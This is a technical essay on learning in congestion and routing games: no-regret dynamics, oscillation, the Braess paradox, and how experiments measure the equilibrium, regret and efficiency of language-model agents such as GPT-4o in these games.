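The endless swing reaches this limit exactly, since 305 + 85 = 390. The general smoothness bound would allow an average cost of 750 here even with no regret. In the 50-agent game of Ezaki and colleagues, the corresponding limit is 60.8 minutes. Trips in the jam took 95 minutes, so external regret must have averaged at least 34 minutes per trip.

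The general bound goes back to Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*. They argued that low regret is a more realistic assumption than equilibrium, because an agent can achieve it with a simple rule and local information, whereas Nash equilibria can be hard even to compute. Their price of total anarchy is the worst average cost of agents without regret, divided by the optimal cost. In atomic games with linear latencies, it equals the ordinary price of anarchy. But when cost is measured as the load on the busiest of n parallel links, the price of total anarchy grows at least as fast as the square root of n, well above the price of anarchy.

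In nonatomic games, low regret also brings the traffic itself close to equilibrium. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett proved this in *Routing Without Regret* (2010, first presented in 2006). On all but a small fraction ε of days, at most a fraction ε of travellers could save more than ε by changing routes, and ε shrinks as regret does. The result holds even if travellers use different learning rules and know nothing about one another.

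The potential function gives a short explanation. Let f be a day's traffic on a link, f* its traffic at a Wardrop equilibrium and c the link's latency function. Travellers with low regret against every fixed route also have low regret against the fixed pattern f*, so on an average day

sum over links of c(f) · (f − f*) ≤ average regret

The nonatomic potential is convex and its slope on each link is c(f), so it exceeds its minimum by no more than the left side and must be close to the minimum on most days. Travellers then have little to gain from switching, provided latencies are not too steep, because on a very steep link a slight excess of traffic causes a long delay. Blum and colleagues show that this condition is necessary. For m parallel links, multiplicative-weights rules with full feedback need a number of days proportional to (log m)/ε² to reduce regret to ε.

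No such result holds for atomic games in general. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) constructs atomic games with linear latencies in which agents without regret choose a strictly dominated route in every round. The agents can do this by rotating through bad routes together, so that any fixed route, even a better one, would sometimes have heavy traffic. This is impossible in the Braess network with 18 agents, because the bridge route beats both others by at least 30 in every round. An agent that avoids the bridge a tenth of the time therefore has an external regret of at least 3 per round, so agents without regret must end up in the bad equilibrium.

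### When steps are too large

Multiplicative weights keeps traffic from swinging endlessly between roads only if its steps are small enough. Consider a nonatomic game with two identical roads whose latency is proportional to traffic. Let a be the learning rate times the latency of a road that carries all the traffic. If everyone updates by multiplicative weights and 60% of travellers start on the left road, its share of traffic changes as follows.

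| Round | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 55% | 50% | 31% |
| 3 | 53% | 50% | 81% |
| 4 | 51% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 51% | 50% | 93% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 7% |

With a = 6, each correction overshoots, and the share of traffic on each route ends up alternating between 93% and 7%. The average total latency is then 1.74 times the optimum. For latencies x^p, Piliouras and colleagues proved that the even split is stable if a is below 2^(p+1)/p, which is 4 in this example, and that above this value traffic ends up in a two-round cycle. As a increases further, the average total latency approaches 2^p times the optimum, or 16 times when p = 4. The equilibrium is optimal, so the price of anarchy is 1 and the whole loss comes from the oscillation.

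Heavy demand has the same effect as a high learning rate, because the rule depends on absolute delays. With latencies of degree 4, doubling the number of travellers multiplies a by 16. The units of cost matter for the same reason. In the two-road simulations of Goodyear and colleagues, a is about 0.34, far below the boundary. If the costs had not been divided by 400, a would have been 135 and the same rule would have produced large swings.

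If the two roads differ, the swings can become chaotic, meaning that traffic never settles into a regular cycle and a tiny change at the start leads to a completely different sequence. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras showed in 2017 that the exponential form of multiplicative weights can produce cycles and chaos even with two agents and two roads, while a variant that multiplies each weight by 1 − η · cost converges. In 2020 Chotibut and colleagues found that, on two roads with an uneven equilibrium split, the exponential form becomes chaotic when demand is high enough. The average cost difference between the roads still goes to zero, so averages over many rounds can look like an equilibrium even though traffic never reaches it in any single round.

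None of this contradicts the theorem of Blum and colleagues, because a rule with a large fixed step does have regret. In the cycle for a = 6, travellers average 87% of the latency of a full road, whereas they would have averaged 50% by staying on one road. To have no regret, they must make their steps smaller over time. Piliouras and colleagues reply that convergence can then take extremely long. They estimate that the number of rounds grows at least in proportion to m^(2p) for m routes and latencies of degree p, which is a factor of 100 million for ten routes and degree 4. They also doubt that independent travellers would know enough about total demand to choose a suitable step. This is a good reason not to expect quick convergence in a large city, but it matters less in a small experiment, where latencies have a known range.

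Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos showed in 2009 that multiplicative weights, with small steps and a finite number of agents, usually leads to a pure equilibrium, which is more than low regret alone guarantees. If every agent chooses between two identical roads by tossing a coin, they are in equilibrium, but an unstable one. When one agent starts to favour the left road, that road becomes slightly slower for the others. They shift to the right, which strengthens the first agent's preference for the left. Over many rounds, each agent settles on one road.

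Real travellers also learn at different speeds. In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) simulated commuters who keep a running estimate of each route's cost and occasionally try one at random. The researchers tracked the inefficiency ratio over time, which they call the "Price of Learning". In their simulations, a new link could raise overall efficiency and still widen inequality, because fast learners took advantage of it before the others adapted.

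### Old information and short memories

Taking turns does not help if agents act on old information. Suppose a notice board lists 13 agents on the right-hand road and 5 on the left, and is not updated until everyone has had a turn. The first four agents to leave the right-hand road benefit, but the other nine see the same numbers and follow.

Michael Mitzenmacher studied this problem in the 1990s for computing jobs that choose among servers. When every job goes to the server with the shortest listed queue, that server is overloaded until the next update. Choosing the better of two randomly picked servers works much better when the list is out of date. Simon Fischer and Berthold Vöcking later analysed routing in which travellers consult a notice board and reconsider their routes at random times. If they always switch to a route that looks faster, traffic oscillates however often the board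 is updated. If they switch with a probability that depends on how much time they appear to save, traffic converges to equilibrium, provided that updates are frequent enough. For example, when agents are split 13 to 5 between two roads, only about three in ten of those on the busier road should move.

Forgetting changes the equilibrium itself. Alqithami (2026), in *Endogenous Information in Routing Games*, models travellers who remember only a few routes, see some others suggested by a navigation system, and choose among these with some randomness. In a "Forgetful Wardrop Equilibrium", the traffic and the distribution of memories reproduce each other. When travellers remember only their last choice, the model reduces to a formula in which the probability of taking a route with latency L is proportional to

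s · e^(−β · L)

Here, s is how prominently the system displays the route, and β is how sensitive travellers are to delay. This version has exactly one equilibrium, which minimises the usual potential plus a term that rewards spreading out. Alqithami points out that day-to-day behaviour need not converge to it.

A poor memory can help. In Pigou's example, if half of the travellers forget the narrow road, the average travel time falls from 60 minutes to the optimal 45. Choosing with some randomness has a similar effect. With β = 5 per hour and both roads equally prominent, about 76% take the narrow road and the average is 49 minutes. Better recall can also make everyone slower. Alqithami proved that on any network with at least two routes, one can choose latencies for which adding routes to travellers' memories increases total delay. These results are mathematical and computational, and include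 no data on what real travellers remember.

### Are the worst equilibria unstable?

In July 2026, Piliouras and colleagues argued that learning agents would hardly ever reach the equilibria behind the 5/2 bound. One of their examples is the four-agent network of Awerbuch and colleagues. In its bad equilibrium, every agent takes a detour but would do equally well going direct. If each agent instead goes direct with a small probability δ, the direct route becomes faster than the detour, by 3δ for the two agents that start at U and by δ for the other two. All four then go direct more often, which increases the advantage further. In simulations, agents that start near the bad equilibrium stay there for a while and then move to the optimal one. In a related three-agent game, the worst equilibrium has the highest potential, so agents whose learning lowers the potential always move away from it.

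This agrees with the later proof by Hill and colleagues that agents are always indifferent in such worst cases. Piliouras and colleagues add that if the costs are changed slightly so that agents prefer the bad equilibrium, only a negligible set of starting points leads there. That claim depends on how small the change is, and it does not extend to the inefficient equilibria of the Braess network and Pigou's nonatomic example, which learners with small steps will approach.

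They also criticise the price of anarchy for depending on constants that have no effect on behaviour. In the game of two identical roads, removing the fixed cost of 210 from both would leave every incentive unchanged but raise the inefficiency ratio of the endless swing from 390/300 = 1.3 to 180/90 = 2. Ratios from games with different fixed costs are therefore hard to compare.

### Do language models have low regret?

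A language model that chooses routes from a prompt does not follow any known learning rule, so its regret has to be measured to know whether it is low. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and other models the past costs of two options and asked for the probability of choosing each one next. The costs were random or followed a rising, falling or periodic trend. In most cases, average regret fell over time, and GPT-4 sometimes did better than standard no-regret algorithms. The results were similar in repeated games between two, three or four models, where each model saw after every round what each of its options would have earned.

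The evidence that average regret approaches zero is weaker. One of the two tests that Park and colleagues used checks only whether average regret falls in more than half of the rounds, which it could do while levelling off well above zero. The other estimates how fast total regret grows. Over 500 rounds of random costs, GPT-4o's total regret grew roughly as t^0.85, compared with t^0.60 for a standard algorithm. At these rates, doubling the number of rounds cuts average regret by 10% for GPT-4o and by 24% for the algorithm. GPT-4o saw only the running total for each option in these 500 rounds, and in another test such totals led to much higher regret than the full history did.

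Later studies are less favourable. Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, start from the finding that language models can fail to reach low regret even in basic tasks, and propose further training to reduce it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, report that models explore too little and often fail to act on what they know. Exploring too little is a particular handicap when agents learn only their own travel times. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) found that when DeepSeek-V3 had to decide which of several forecasters to follow, its regret was lower if it kept notes from round to round. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 are now old models, and newer ones may do better.

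The cases in which GPT-4 failed are the most relevant to routing. When the better option alternated, the model detected the pattern and had low regret. When Park and colleagues added noise to a similar alternating sequence, they could no longer rule out that its regret grew in proportion to time. The same happened when they always assigned the high loss to whichever option the model was more likely to choose. Other agents can create both situations on two identical roads. If every agent takes the road that was faster last time, the faster road alternates. If all agents run on the same model and tend to choose the same road, that road becomes the crowded one.

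## Why test language-model agents on routing, and how should a run be scored?

In a routing game, the costs an agent faces depend on the other agents' choices. This is the main difficulty of congestion, and it is absent when a language model chooses between options whose costs a researcher has drawn in advance. The theory of routing games is also unusually complete. For the networks in the main experiments, one can work out the equilibria and the social optimum by hand. For larger networks, a computer can find a pure equilibrium quickly if all agents share an origin and a destination, as *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2026) notes. The rules are the same for 2 agents and for 2,000, so an experimenter can change the size of the group without changing the task.

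People have played these games too. Goodyear and colleagues took their costs, the 18 players and the 40 rounds from a 2009 laboratory experiment by Amnon Rapoport and colleagues, and adapted their prompt from the instructions given to its human players. Ezaki and colleagues recruited groups of people for their own two-road game and showed them the same traffic messages that the agents saw. Neither comparison is exact, because Rapoport's players tried both networks one after the other while each group of agents played only one, and the people in Ezaki's study earned a bonus for short trips.

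Language-model agents can also be compared with learning algorithms, including multiplicative weights, EXP3 and simpler models of trial and error. Ezaki and colleagues simulated travellers who initially expect either road to take 60 minutes. After each trip, they move their estimate for the road they took 30% of the way towards the time they experienced. They then favour the road with the lower estimate, at odds of about 2.7 to 1 if the estimates differ by 10 minutes. The model takes no text as input, so adding a warning to a traffic message has no effect on the simulated travellers' choices.

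### One road that is always better, or two that are equally good

The two standard games test different abilities. In the Braess network with 18 agents, an agent can work out from the link costs, without predicting what the others will do, that the bridge route is always cheapest. But the group does worse if everyone takes it.

Such a calculation doesn't help when two roads are identical, because neither is better in itself. If 18 copies of a model reason the same way from the same prompt, they all take the same road and jam it. To do well, they need randomness or different experiences to lead them to different choices.

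Failures in the two games also mean different things. In the Braess network, low total cost and low regret conflict. At the social optimum, with four agents on the bridge route and seven on each outer route, every agent on an outer route could cut its cost from 320 to 230 by switching to the bridge. Agents that avoid the bridge may therefore be cooperating, or they may not have noticed that switching would lower their cost. Cooperation is plausible, because *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that models sharing network resources tended towards cooperative outcomes if the prompt gave them a goal over many rounds and did not present the game as zero-sum. The models often appealed to fairness in their written reasoning. On two equal roads, a jam benefits almost nobody, so cooperation cannot explain it.

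### Why not simpler games, or richer ones?

Much of the earlier research used two-player games with a small table of payoffs, such as the prisoner's dilemma. According to the survey *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025), models often miss the best action in these games but can play more like humans in richer games with conversation.

Results for two players may not carry over to groups. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in single-round games without communication, telling each model only that its counterparts were copies of itself. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna usually beat the equilibrium payoff and often came close to the best joint outcome. Small open models did well when both players had to choose the same action, but several did very badly when they had to choose different ones. The researchers then tested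 the small models in games between teams of two or three. In a congestion game with two actions, eight of the eleven did worse than equilibrium. The two best small models clearly beat equilibrium in that game but fell slightly below it when there were three actions. The researchers left Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna out of the team games because of the cost, so it is unknown whether those models would keep their advantage in larger groups.

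Games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which players talk and try to identify hidden opponents, involve many agents, but Goodyear and colleagues object that they lack well-defined equilibria. Every finite game does have an equilibrium, but nobody knows how to compute one for a game of free conversation, so an experimenter can see who won but can't measure how far the players were from equilibrium.

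### The measures

To measure the distance from equilibrium in routing, Goodyear and colleagues count agents. Their deviation score for a round is

d = sum over routes of | agents on the route − agents on it at equilibrium |

With 18 agents on two identical roads, a split of 13 to 5 scores 4 + 4 = 8, because one road has four agents too many and the other has four too few, so each misplaced agent counts twice. The maximum is 18 on two roads and 36 in the Braess network, so scores from the two games can't be compared directly. If the number of agents is odd, the score should measure the distance to the nearest equilibrium. *A Framework for Exploring Social Interactions in Multiagent Decision-Making for Two-Queue Systems* (2026) proves that a split between two identical queues is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the two counts differ by at most one.

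Each round should be scored before the results are averaged. If all 18 agents alternate together between the two roads, each road averages nine agents, which is the equilibrium number, even though every round is as far from equilibrium as possible.

For two equal roads, Ezaki and colleagues use imbalance, the average distance between a road's share of the agents and one half. It runs from 0 for an even split to 0.5 when everyone takes the same road. In their game, the share p on either road also determines the average travel time in a round:

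average travel time = 60 + 160 · (p − ½)² minutes

Switching is the fraction of agents that change roads from one round to the next. Goodyear and colleagues report it as the number of changes per agent, which can be at most 39 in 40 rounds. Switching can be high even at equilibrium, since agents that choose by coin toss change roads half the time. Together, imbalance and switching distinguish a jam that stays on one road from a jam that moves between roads. Ezaki and colleagues call a run "frozen" if imbalance is at least 0.25, switching is at most 20%, and the same road is the busier one for at least ten rounds in a row.

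Per-round regret is the delay an agent could have avoided in a single round by taking another route. External regret is the delay it could have avoided over the whole run by keeping to one route. Both calculations must include the delay that the agent would add to the other route. If every agent's per-round regret is zero, their choices in that round form a pure Nash equilibrium. The regret that Goodyear and colleagues report is per-round regret, so it cannot be compared directly with the guarantees for no-regret learning, which apply to external regret.

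Goodyear and colleagues test whether a group approaches equilibrium over time by computing Kendall's tau between the round number and the deviation score. If there are no ties, tau is the share of all pairs of rounds in which the later round had the higher score, minus the share in which it had the lower score. A value of −1 means that the score fell in every round, and a value near 0 means that there was no trend.

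Tau does not measure how much the score changes. In the Braess network, scores of 36, 34, 32 and 30 give a tau of −1, and so do scores of 36, 20, 8 and 0, although only the second group reaches equilibrium. Tau is undefined for a group that starts at equilibrium and stays there, because its score never varies. For this reason, Goodyear and colleagues could not compute it for two of their runs.

The last measure, the inefficiency ratio, has the drawback of depending on fixed travel times. Sinishaw and colleagues use a score that avoids this. It is −1 for the worst possible outcome, 0 for the worst equilibrium in which all agents follow the same strategy, and +1 for the optimum. But on two equal roads, the equilibrium and the optimum are so close that a small difference in travel time changes the score a lot. With 50 agents, a trip averages 60.8 minutes at the equilibrium, where each agent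 chooses a road by coin toss, and 60 at the optimum, so an average of 60.4 would score +0.5.

### Three outcomes side by side

The table gives these measures for three outcomes. In the first, all 18 agents take the bridge in the Braess network. The other two are jams in the 50-agent game of Ezaki and colleagues, where a road with n of the N agents takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. In the standing jam, the same 47 agents take one road every day and the other three take the other. In the moving jam, 48 agents travel together and change roads every day, while the other two always take the road the 48 don't. For both jams, the table gives the regret of an agent in the larger group. The last column gives expected values for 50 agents that each choose a road by tossing a fair coin.

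| | All 18 on the bridge | Standing jam, 47:3 | Moving jam, 48:2 | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium? | yes | no | no | yes, mixed |
| Deviation score | 0 | 44 | 46 | 5.6 |
| Imbalance | – | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Switching | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Per-round regret | 0 | 68.8 | 72.0 | 4.5 |
| External regret per round | 0 | 68.8 | 36.0 | near 0 |
| Average cost or time | 360 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 60.8 |
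| Inefficiency ratio | 1.21 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.01 |
| Score from −1 to +1 | 0 | −0.77 | −0.84 | 0 |

On the bridge, no agent could have done better by changing only its own route, yet the total cost is 21% above the optimum. An experimenter who looked only at the inefficiency ratio might wrongly conclude that the agents had chosen badly.

In the standing jam, an agent on the crowded road could cut its trip from 95.2 minutes to 26.4 if it alone switched roads. Since the jam is on the same road every day, the agent could save these 68.8 minutes daily by moving once and staying there. Its external regret is therefore as high as its per-round regret.

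In the moving jam, an agent in the crowd takes 96.8 minutes but would take 24.8 if it alone switched roads that day, so its per-round regret is 72 minutes. If it had always taken the same road, it would have averaged (96.8 + 24.8)/2 = 60.8 minutes, so its external regret is 36 minutes. The moving jam wastes slightly more time than the standing jam but has only about half the external regret, so an experimenter needs to measure both kinds of regret to tell what went wrong.

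The standing jam's ratio of 1.52 is well above 4/3, the limit for two parallel roads with affine latencies even when the number of agents is finite. The jam can exceed this limit because the theorem applies only to equilibria. Its proof relies on no agent being able to gain by switching roads, but 47 of the 50 agents in the jam could each save more than an hour by doing so.

Volatility, a common measure in the closely related Minority Game, would miss the standing jam. In that game, agents repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) uses volatility to measure how well a group spreads out. Volatility is the variance over time of the difference between the two sides, divided by the number of agents, and it equals 1 if everyone tosses a coin. The moving jam has a volatility of about 42. In the standing jam,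 the difference is 44 every day, so the volatility is zero, which looks better than chance. Replacing the variance with the mean squared difference fixes this and gives about 39 for the standing jam.

### Threats to validity

The Braess paradox is in many textbooks, so a model may score well by recognising the network and recalling that everyone ends up on the bridge. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* that Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, did well on famous two-player games but often failed on games with random payoffs. Even its best of four attempts came close to equilibrium in only 34% of games with two actions per player and 2% of those with five. It did worse when shown solved examples. Larger models may do better, but experimenters cannot assume they will.

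One remedy is to disguise the game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) turned tic-tac-toe into an equivalent game about numbers in a magic square and checked how often the models' reasoning named the original. For routing, keeping the Braess network but changing the answer would reveal even more, because a model that merely remembered the paradox would still choose the bridge. If the network's two fixed links cost 80 instead of 210, no agent takes the bridge in any equilibrium, and the 18 agents split evenly between the outer routes at a cost of 170 each.

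Language models also tend to prefer certain labels. Goodyear and colleagues renamed the intermediate points A and B as L and R to reduce this bias. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), a model strongly favoured particular card decks in its first choice, and shuffling the decks weakened but did not remove the effect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) drew a random pair of letters as labels for each trial and shuffled their order in every round. But some recent experiments still use fixed labels. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, always called the options A and B, in that order, and lists this as an unresolved problem.

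The usual remedies work less well on two equal roads, where a shared preference for a label is enough to cause a jam. If every agent in the 50-agent game chose "Route A" nine times out of ten, the average trip would take about 86 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues swap the names of the roads between runs, which shows whether a jam follows the label but does not prevent the jam, because all agents in a run see the same names. Swapping the names for half the agents within a run would cut the average to 60.3 minutes, slightly better than coin tosses, but the group would look well coordinated only because the experimenter had split it in two. It is therefore better to keep the labels the same within each run and report how much the results change when they are swapped between runs.

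Prompts can also push agents towards the behaviour that an experiment is meant to detect. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), agents decide whether to go to a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than 70% of them go. Their prompt includes the words "going to the bar is usually the better choice" and advice to stay at home only if they expect a crowd. High attendance in such an experiment may only show that the agents followed the prompt.

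Ezaki and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their prompts, which all asked agents to consider how other drivers might react. This may have encouraged agents to avoid the less crowded road in the belief that others would rush to it. Small differences in wording also matter, since one of two rewordings of their warning produced a weaker jam. A run without the request to anticipate others would show how much of the effect depends on that request.

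Counting agents instead of runs makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Ezaki and colleagues' main experiment had 118,000 decisions but only 40 runs. The agents in a run are not independent, because an early crowd on one road affects the travel times they all see later. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, found that interaction can change even how agents answer unrelated questions. After 30 rounds of conversation, copies of one model had shifted about 0.18 points more per trait on a personality questionnaire than copies that had not interacted. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat each group as a single observation. Agents in routing games do not talk to each other, but they do affect each other's travel times, and Ezaki and colleagues also treat each group as a single observation.

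This makes the number of runs crucial. With three runs in each of two conditions, an exact two-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.10, however large the difference and however many agents took part. With ten pairs of runs that all differ in the same direction, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.002. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises earlier simulations for relying on a single run and uses 30 runs. Chong and colleagues had only one to three runs per setting and describe their experiment as a pilot.

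Scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how agents choosing at random would score. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied simple learning algorithms that competed repeatedly for a single prize. The algorithms often scored above 0.9 out of 1 for the fairness of their rewards, but on one measure of turn-taking they did 34% to 74% worse than random agents.

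The choice of random baseline also matters. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents each decided whether to draw on a resource with limited capacity. Drawing wins if there is enough for everyone who draws; otherwise, abstaining wins. Larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. The baseline was a group in which each agent draws with probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. With three agents and a capacity of one, this group overloads the resource only 26% of the time.

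That baseline is a reasonable target for safety, but it is not an equilibrium. If the other two agents each draw with probability p, drawing wins with probability (1 − p)² and abstaining wins with probability p². These probabilities are equal at p = ½, where overload occurs half the time. With four agents and a capacity of two, overload occurs 57% of the time at equilibrium. The comparison is rough because the experiments combined several group sizes and capacities, but the smaller models seem to have been close to equilibrium, and the larger ones did worse.

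On two equal roads, the baseline is easy to choose because tossing a fair coin is both an equilibrium and nearly optimal. In the Braess network, random choice can be mistaken for cooperation. If each of the 18 agents picks one of the three routes with equal probability, their expected total cost is 5,480, only 2% above the social optimum and far below the equilibrium cost of 6,480.

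## Do language-model agents fall into Braess's paradox?

In the Braess network with 18 agents, the bridge route has the lowest cost for each agent whatever the others do. But when all of them take it, each has a cost of 360, compared with 300 for an even split without the bridge. Goodyear and colleagues ran groups of GPT-4o agents on this network. In some groups almost all agents took the bridge, while in others an average of fewer than five of the 18 did per round. The groups differed only in the state representation, the part of the prompt that reports earlier rounds.

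### What an agent reads

Each prompt opens with the rules, including the cost of every link and a worked example. An agent receives 400 points per round and keeps what is left after its travel cost, so a cost of 300 means a payoff of 100. The record of earlier rounds follows the rules, and the prompt ends with a request to think step by step and name a route.

The record gives either the agent's payoff or its regret for each round. It always includes the agent's own choices, and sometimes also the number of agents on each route. Suppose an agent on the two-road network took O-L-D with 16 others, while one agent took O-R-D. The record of that round would contain the following.

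| | With payoffs | With regrets |
|---|---|---|
| Own actions only | Choice: O-L-D. Payoff: 20 | Choice: O-L-D. Regret: 150 |
| Everyone's actions | Choice: O-L-D. Distribution: 17 on O-L-D, 1 on O-R-D. Payoff: 20 | Choice: O-L-D. Distribution: 17 on O-L-D, 1 on O-R-D. Regret: 150 |

The payoff is 20 because the trip cost 380. The regret is 150 because the agent's cost would have been only 230 if it alone had switched.

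The record also comes in two layouts. In a full chat, the prompt is a transcript of the rules followed by the agent's reply, with its reasoning, and the result for each earlier round. By round 40 it contains 39 of the agent's own replies. In a summary, the prompt gives the rules and then lists the result of every earlier round, without the agent's past reasoning.

The eight state representations come from combining two layouts, two kinds of feedback and two levels of detail about actions. Goodyear and colleagues abbreviate them with letters, but "O" means only the agent's own actions in their results and everyone's actions in an overview table, so it is safer to spell the names out.

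### How many agents took the bridge

| Layout | Feedback | Actions shown | Average number on the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat | payoffs | everyone's | 4.74 |
| Full chat | payoffs | own only | 8.25 |
| Full chat | regrets | everyone's | 9.90 |
| Full chat | regrets | own only | 17.52 |
| Summary | payoffs | everyone's | 10.88 |
| Summary | payoffs | own only | 15.90 |
| Summary | regrets | everyone's | 17.36 |
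| Summary | regrets | own only | 17.71 |
| EXP3 | | | 13.81 |
| Multiplicative weights | | | 13.87 |
| People | | | 14.82 |
| Equilibrium | | | 18 |

Each of the three changes increased the use of the bridge, whatever the other two settings were. Replacing payoffs with regrets added 5.7 agents on average, replacing the full chat with a summary added 5.4, and hiding the other agents' actions added 4.1. Regrets mattered just as much as summaries on this network, although Goodyear and colleagues describe the effect of summaries as their clearest finding. All three groups that averaged more than 17 agents on the bridge were shown regrets. The average for one of them, the group shown the full chat, regrets and only their own actions, is doubtful because the averages for its three routes add up to 18.42 agents, and there were only 18. The true number on the bridge may have been about 17.1.

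At the other extreme, 4.74 is lower than the 6 agents expected on the bridge if everyone chose among the three routes at random. These agents probably moved away from the bridge as they gained experience. Round 1 has no history to report, so all eight groups start from the same prompt. The agents given summaries, regrets and only their own actions chose an outer route about a dozen times per run, out of 720 choices. Even if all of those choices fell in round 1, about six agents must have taken the bridge in that round, which is more than 4.74.

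GPT-4o compares less favourably with people than its best figure suggests. Under the rules in the prompt, adapted from the human experiment, each player is supposed to learn their payoff and the number of drivers on every route after each round. Only two of the eight representations include both. Agents given these two averaged 4.74 and 10.88 drivers on the bridge, well below the 14.82 for people.

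The comparison with the learning algorithms has the opposite problem, because the algorithms' averages include many early rounds in which they are still learning that the bridge is better. A language-model agent receives the link costs before its first choice, so it could take the bridge from the start.

### Did the bridge make the agents worse off?

Judging whether the bridge did harm requires comparing these results with the same model's results without the bridge. In all but one of the eight groups without it, each road carried an average of between 8.6 and 9.4 agents, close to the equilibrium of nine. In the full-chat groups, however, the crowd kept moving from one road to the other, and these swings cancelled out in the averages. The less busy road carried only about 15% of the agents in a typical round, or fewer than three, compared with about 40% in the summary groups.

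The agents given summaries, regrets and only their own actions were the one group that split unevenly on average, with 7.86 on O-L-D and 10.14 on O-R-D. They also switched roads far less often than the learning algorithms did. One agent said it was staying on O-R-D because that road had consistently given it little regret. Staying on the same road keeps traffic steady, but can leave a few agents on a road that is slightly too busy.

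If the spreads that Goodyear and colleagues print beside their averages are standard deviations from round to round, the published figures are enough to estimate average cost on both networks. This is because total cost on these networks depends only on the mean and variance of the number of agents on each route. For the language-model groups, standard deviations are much more plausible than standard errors, which is how the paper seems to present the spreads. In the full-chat groups on two roads, the spread is about 7 agents, and four averages between 8.79 and 9.03 would be a remarkable coincidence if each were that uncertain.

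| Layout, feedback and actions shown | Estimated cost without the bridge | Estimated cost with the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat, payoffs, everyone's | 359 | 349 |
| Full chat, payoffs, own only | 358 | 325 |
| Full chat, regrets, everyone's | 350 | 329 |
| Full chat, regrets, own only | 371 | 353 |
| Summary, payoffs, everyone's | 314 | 319 |
| Summary, payoffs, own only | 306 | 347 |
| Summary, regrets, everyone's | 310 | 356 |
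| Summary, regrets, own only | 306 | 358 |
| Equilibrium | 300 | 360 |

By these estimates, the summary groups fell into Braess's paradox. The bridge raised their costs by between 5 and 52 points per agent and round. The full-chat groups were better off with the bridge because they did so badly without it. One of them kept swinging between two roads and had a cost of 371 points, more than the 360 of the bad equilibrium. The paradox compares two equilibria, so agents far from equilibrium on the original network may gain from a new link that would harm agents who had settled.

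Closeness to equilibrium is therefore a poor measure of how well a group did. Of the eight groups on the bridge network, the one closest to equilibrium had the highest cost, 358. The group given summaries, payoffs and everyone's actions had the lowest, 319, with only about 11 agents on the bridge. Goodyear and colleagues reverse the colours in their payoff chart for this network, so that lower payoffs look more desirable. This is reasonable for simulating selfish drivers, but anyone who wants language models to choose routes for real travellers should prefer the group with the lowest cost.

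Avoiding the bridge doesn't guarantee low costs either. The group that averaged 4.74 agents on the bridge would have had an average cost of about 298, practically the optimum, if its agents had kept to their average split among the routes throughout. Instead, they crowded onto the same outer route, and their average cost was about 349. None of the eight groups did as well as agents choosing among the three routes at random, whose average cost would be 304.

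The group at 319 showed little sign of cooperating. One of its agents reasoned that the bridge would be congested if everyone thought alike, and looked for a route with an acceptable payoff for itself. Each agent that stayed off the bridge gave up at least 30 points in that round, so the group seems to have benefited from its members' mistakes.

### Why summaries and regrets help

Goodyear and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the agents' written reasoning. Agents given the full chat tend to react only to the previous round. Agents who see everyone's actions predict what others will do, but often draw the wrong conclusion. On the two-road network, for example, one agent expected drivers to leave O-R-D for O-L-D and then chose O-L-D too. Agents shown payoffs think about the risk of congestion, while those shown regrets stay on routes where their regret was low.

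The evidence for this is thin. The appendix describes 16 replies, one for each combination of representation and network, each from a single agent in the last round of one run. Goodyear and colleagues call their observations anecdotal. An agent's written reasoning may also not determine its choice. But the study's results and the structure of the two networks allow some further checks.

On the bridge network, regret is a very strong hint to take the bridge. An agent on the bridge always has a regret of zero, and an agent on an outer route always has a regret of at least 30. If agents stay on a route after a regret of zero and otherwise try one they have not tried yet, all 18 will be on the bridge by the third round, even if they understand nothing about link costs or other drivers.

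Past payoffs can mislead an agent about which route to take. With two agents on the bridge and eight on each outer route, the bridge gives a payoff of 200 and the outer routes give 90. When everyone is on the bridge, it gives only 40. An agent that remembers getting 90 on an outer route may conclude that it should go back, although it would now get only 10 there. The bridge payoff fell because others joined the bridge. Unlike a list of payoffs, regret separates that effect from the effect of the agent's own choice.

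Agents that saw payoffs and everyone's actions also had the link costs, so they could have calculated their regret themselves. Telling them their regret gave them no new information, but it still raised the number of agents on the bridge from 4.74 to 9.90 in full chats and from 10.88 to 17.36 in summaries. This suggests that GPT-4o often didn't do the calculation or got it wrong.

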